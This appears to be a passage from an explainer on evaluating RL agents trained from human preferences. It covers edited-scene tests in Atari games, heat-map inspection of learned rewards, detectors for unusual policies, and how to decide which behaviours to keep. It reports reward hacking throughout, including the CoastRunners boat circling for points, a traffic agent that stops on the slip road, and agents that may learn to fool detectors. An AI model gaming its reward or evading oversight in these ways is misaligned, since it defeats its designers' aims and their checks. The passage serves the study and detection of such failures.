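An agent may do the right thing only in the exact situation in which it practised. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel, and the ball can then go through and bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, breaking many bricks quickly. Trained agents often do this, and researchers had speculated that they were pursuing a strategy. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, tested this famous claim by rebuilding Atari games so that researchers can pause a game, edit it and let the agent play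 on.

For each brick, Foley and colleagues removed the rest of its column so that one hit would open a tunnel, then ran each agent 30 times on the resulting board. An agent that aims for tunnels should finish any of them quickly, but the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. One agent tended to send the ball to the right of the screen and another to the centre column, wherever the gap was. The second agent averaged 777 of a possible 864 points, so its score did not show that it was good at making only one tunnel.

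The agents did better when the researchers changed the launch angle of the first ball, even to angles the agents may never have seen in training. But when the launch was steep, the stronger agent sometimes bounced the ball straight up and down from the middle of the paddle without making progress.

Changing the scene can miss a problem because nobody tries the right change or because the change has no effect. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) point out in *Toybox* that enemies in the maze game Amidar seem to follow a fixed list of positions. If a researcher moves an enemy next to the player, the enemy jumps to the next position on its list, so the test does not show whether the agent avoids enemies.

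An agent that fails in a changed scene may still be worth keeping. Foley and colleagues accept an agent that fits its training world closely if nobody will use it anywhere else. For example, a backflip for an animation may need to work on only one floor.

### Looking at what the learned reward responds to

The checks so far test behaviour, but a team can also test the reward network directly by finding out which parts of its input change its output. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) first made a heat map, either by calculating how much a slight change in each pixel would change the reward or by blurring one part of the picture at a time. They used the map to guess what the network might be doing, then made artificial pictures to test the guess.

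In one small grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. A network trained to predict this reward matched it closely. A heat map showed that the network's output depended mainly on the picture after each move, although the true rule also used the picture before it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 1 whenever the picture after the move showed no goal, because an agent standing on the goal hides it. When they removed the goal from the picture, the network gave nearly 1. When they added a second goal, it gave nearly 0 even though the agent had reached the first.

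Agents trained on the faulty reward in a world with two goals still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network's reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly lower everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The faulty reward would fail badly in a world where the agent could destroy the goals, because it would reward the agent for destroying them.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the learned reward responded most to the score display. In Breakout it responded to the ball, because the displayed score changed one step too late to help. Blacking out the score, as the 2017 experiments did, prevents this shortcut. These reward networks learned from the true reward. Networks that learn from a few hundred human choices have much less information and could easily learn stranger shortcuts.

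Heat maps are easy to over-interpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that 11 papers made 46 claims based on heat maps of policies, and that only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. In Breakout, a map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent was aiming at it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the bright area didn't reliably follow. In Amidar, they altered the displayed score during play. The maps hardly changed, but the agent earned less reward, usually because it died early. The maps showed that the score mattered but not how the agent used it.

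Inspecting a learned reward can reveal a suspicious dependence, but it can't show whether an agent will exploit it. Michaud and colleagues warn that finding no problems may give a false sense of security. Designers could use a simpler reward that people can read, such as a decision tree, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that readable rewards sometimes perform worse, and instead explains networks that have already been trained.

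### Flagging unusual policies automatically

All these checks take time, so it would help if software could pick out the policies that need them. Pan and colleagues tried this by comparing each new policy with a trusted one that people had found acceptable. At regular intervals, their software asks how likely each policy would be to take each action in the new policy's current situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance,

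$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

where $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the two policies' probabilities of taking action $a$. If the trusted policy accelerates 90 per cent of the time and brakes 10 per cent, and the new one does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. Identical policies score 0, and policies with no action in common score 1.

The researchers tested three such detectors on 74 policies for traffic and epidemic control. One researcher had labelled 38 of the policies as problematic based on their true rewards. They measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The results ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. In the epidemic task, a detector using the average distance over an attempt reached 59.5 per cent, while one using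 the difference between the largest and smallest distances reached 88.1 per cent. In one of the traffic tasks, the average did better, so a designer would not have known in advance which to trust. The samples were also small, with only 13 policies in the epidemic task, and the researchers had left out ambiguous policies.

A more basic problem is that detectors of this kind measure how unusual a policy is, and a new behaviour is unusual even when it is the intended one. A Hopper doing backflips, for example, is very unlike any trusted Hopper. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

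An alarm is still worth having, because larger agents can fail in ways that the behaviour of smaller ones gives no warning of. In one traffic simulation, the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged onto the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped on the slip road and never merged, which raised the average speed but left their passengers stuck.

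Later work has tried more detectors on more data. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) covers 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Its remedies reduced reward hacking by up to 54.6 per cent in controlled tests, but it reports more difficulty in practice, because false alarms cause problems and agents adapt. Pan and colleagues had foreseen that an agent trained to avoid the alarm might learn to fool the detector.

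Most of the newest work concerns language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a shift towards detectors that examine a model's internal activity, because checking outputs for known tricks misses new ones. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 examples to test how well language models detect reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into the test environments, so software can determine with certainty whether an agent used one. A robotics team could similarly include a camera angle from which a false grasp looks real. This would show whether the agent learns to use that exploit, but not whether it has found another.

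### Four cases and what to do in each

The team gives the results of these checks to an observer who has also watched the behaviour from several cameras, then compares the observer's verdict with the learned reward. This reward has no natural zero, so it counts as high only if it is higher than the reward the same version of the network gives to other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent.

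| | Informed observer approves | Informed observer disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| **High learned reward** | Keep the policy | Find the cause, then add labels or rewrite the instructions |
| **Low learned reward** | Save the policy, add labels and continue | Discard the policy and train further |

If the policy earns a high reward and the verdict is good, the team can keep the policy for the conditions it has tested. If the team also wants to reuse the reward, it should first train new agents on it.

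If a behaviour earns a high learned reward but is judged bad, the learned reward is wrong, and the fix depends on the labels. If few labels cover the bad behaviour, the team should add some and continue training, as was done with online feedback in the Atari games. If raters saw the behaviour clearly and preferred it because of their instructions, the team should rewrite the instructions. If raters misjudged the behaviour because of the camera angle, the team should change the angle before collecting more labels, since labels from the same view would only reinforce the mistake.

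After the instructions or camera change, the reward is still fitted to the old labels as well as the new ones. If raters favoured a behaviour in 600 old labels and opposed it in 100 new ones, the reward will mostly follow the old labels. The team should relabel the affected pairs or drop them. Relabelling 600 pairs at five seconds each takes 50 minutes.

If a behaviour is judged good but receives a low learned reward, the reward undervalues it, as it undervalued winning points in Pong. Further training will probably remove the behaviour, so the team should save a copy first. It can then ask raters to compare the behaviour with those the reward currently scores higher.

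If a policy gets a low reward and looks bad on video, the team can discard it, but they should also find a recording of better behaviour and check what reward that gets. If the reward is higher, the agent needs more practice or better exploration. If it isn't, the learned reward also needs more labels.

### A surprise that looks wrong

The table depends on the observer's verdict being right, which is hardest to know when a behaviour is both strange and effective. In a well-known example from 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo was playing the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. On the 37th move, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote an account that players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players now consider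 the move reasonable.

Leike and colleagues contrast this move with exploiting a bug in a simulator, and argue that the user's intentions distinguish the two. In Go, they are easy to tell apart because the user wants to win and the rules determine who won. For most simulated behaviours, people don't fully agree on the aim or haven't written it down.

Breakout's tunnel is one such surprise, and the agent's score depended heavily on discovering it. Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations from an expert who never tunnelled and averaged 38 points. When the software automatically labelled clips of this expert as better than clips of the early agent, the final results got worse.

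Ibarz and colleagues don't report what contractors thought of clips that showed tunnelling. But the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the paddle hits nothing while the ball is above the wall, so they could easily have preferred an ordinary rally. Given the tests by Foley and colleagues, a team shouldn't expect the agent to tunnel on a different board. The tests don't make the tunnel less valuable, because the bricks break whether or not the agent planned it.

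The Walker that used only one of its two legs is a harder case. It got the maximum benchmark score, but *PEBBLE* describes its gait as undesirable.

### Whose verdict should count

One option is to let the raters' first judgement decide, although they would also have kept the false grasp. The method is meant to capture what people want but can't put into a formula, and their immediate reaction is the most direct evidence of that. A team can collect these reactions cheaply from many people who don't know which agent they are watching. Explanations give the team a chance to persuade raters to change their minds, especially when its members have spent weeks on the agent and want to keep it. If the robot will appear in a film, the audience will see only what is on screen.

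A second answer is to let **the judgement after full information** decide. People still make the choice, but only after they learn the facts. They can then reject a grasp that touches nothing, or change their minds about a strange move that works. But this takes much longer, somebody has to choose which facts to show, and informed people may still disagree. Leike and colleagues leave open whose preferences should count in that case.

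The remaining answer is that **a measured outcome** should decide what to keep. A measurement doesn't depend on taste or on what a behaviour looks like, and anyone can repeat it. It can also show that a discovery experts would have rejected was a good one, as winning did for AlphaGo's move. But it works only if it measures the whole aim. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

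The three answers lead to different decisions about the tunnel and the Walker.

| Who or what decides | Breakout tunnel | One-legged Walker |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Probably reject | Reject |
| Judgement after full information | Keep | Probably reject |
| Measured outcome | Keep | Keep |

The raters would probably accept the tunnel once they saw how many bricks it breaks, because their preference for hitting the ball came from a mistake about how to play well. The researchers, however, could already see that the Walker used one leg, and they wanted it to use two. A maximum score doesn't address their objection to the gait, because the benchmark doesn't reward using both legs.

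The best default is for people to judge a behaviour after seeing full information about it, including measured outcomes. Of the three options, only this one can reject both the false grasp and the boat going in circles while keeping the tunnel. It is too slow to use for every training label, but a team needs it only for the final decision and for behaviours that surprise someone.

Someone who needed a sturdy robot might still prefer the Walker's one-legged gait if it led to fewer falls after a push or put less force on the joints. *PEBBLE* reports neither measurement. A team in this position should write down which results would change its mind before measuring, so that it can't choose the ones that suit its first impression. It should also tell the next raters what it decided, in this case that broken bricks matter more than hits in Breakout and that the Walker must use both legs.
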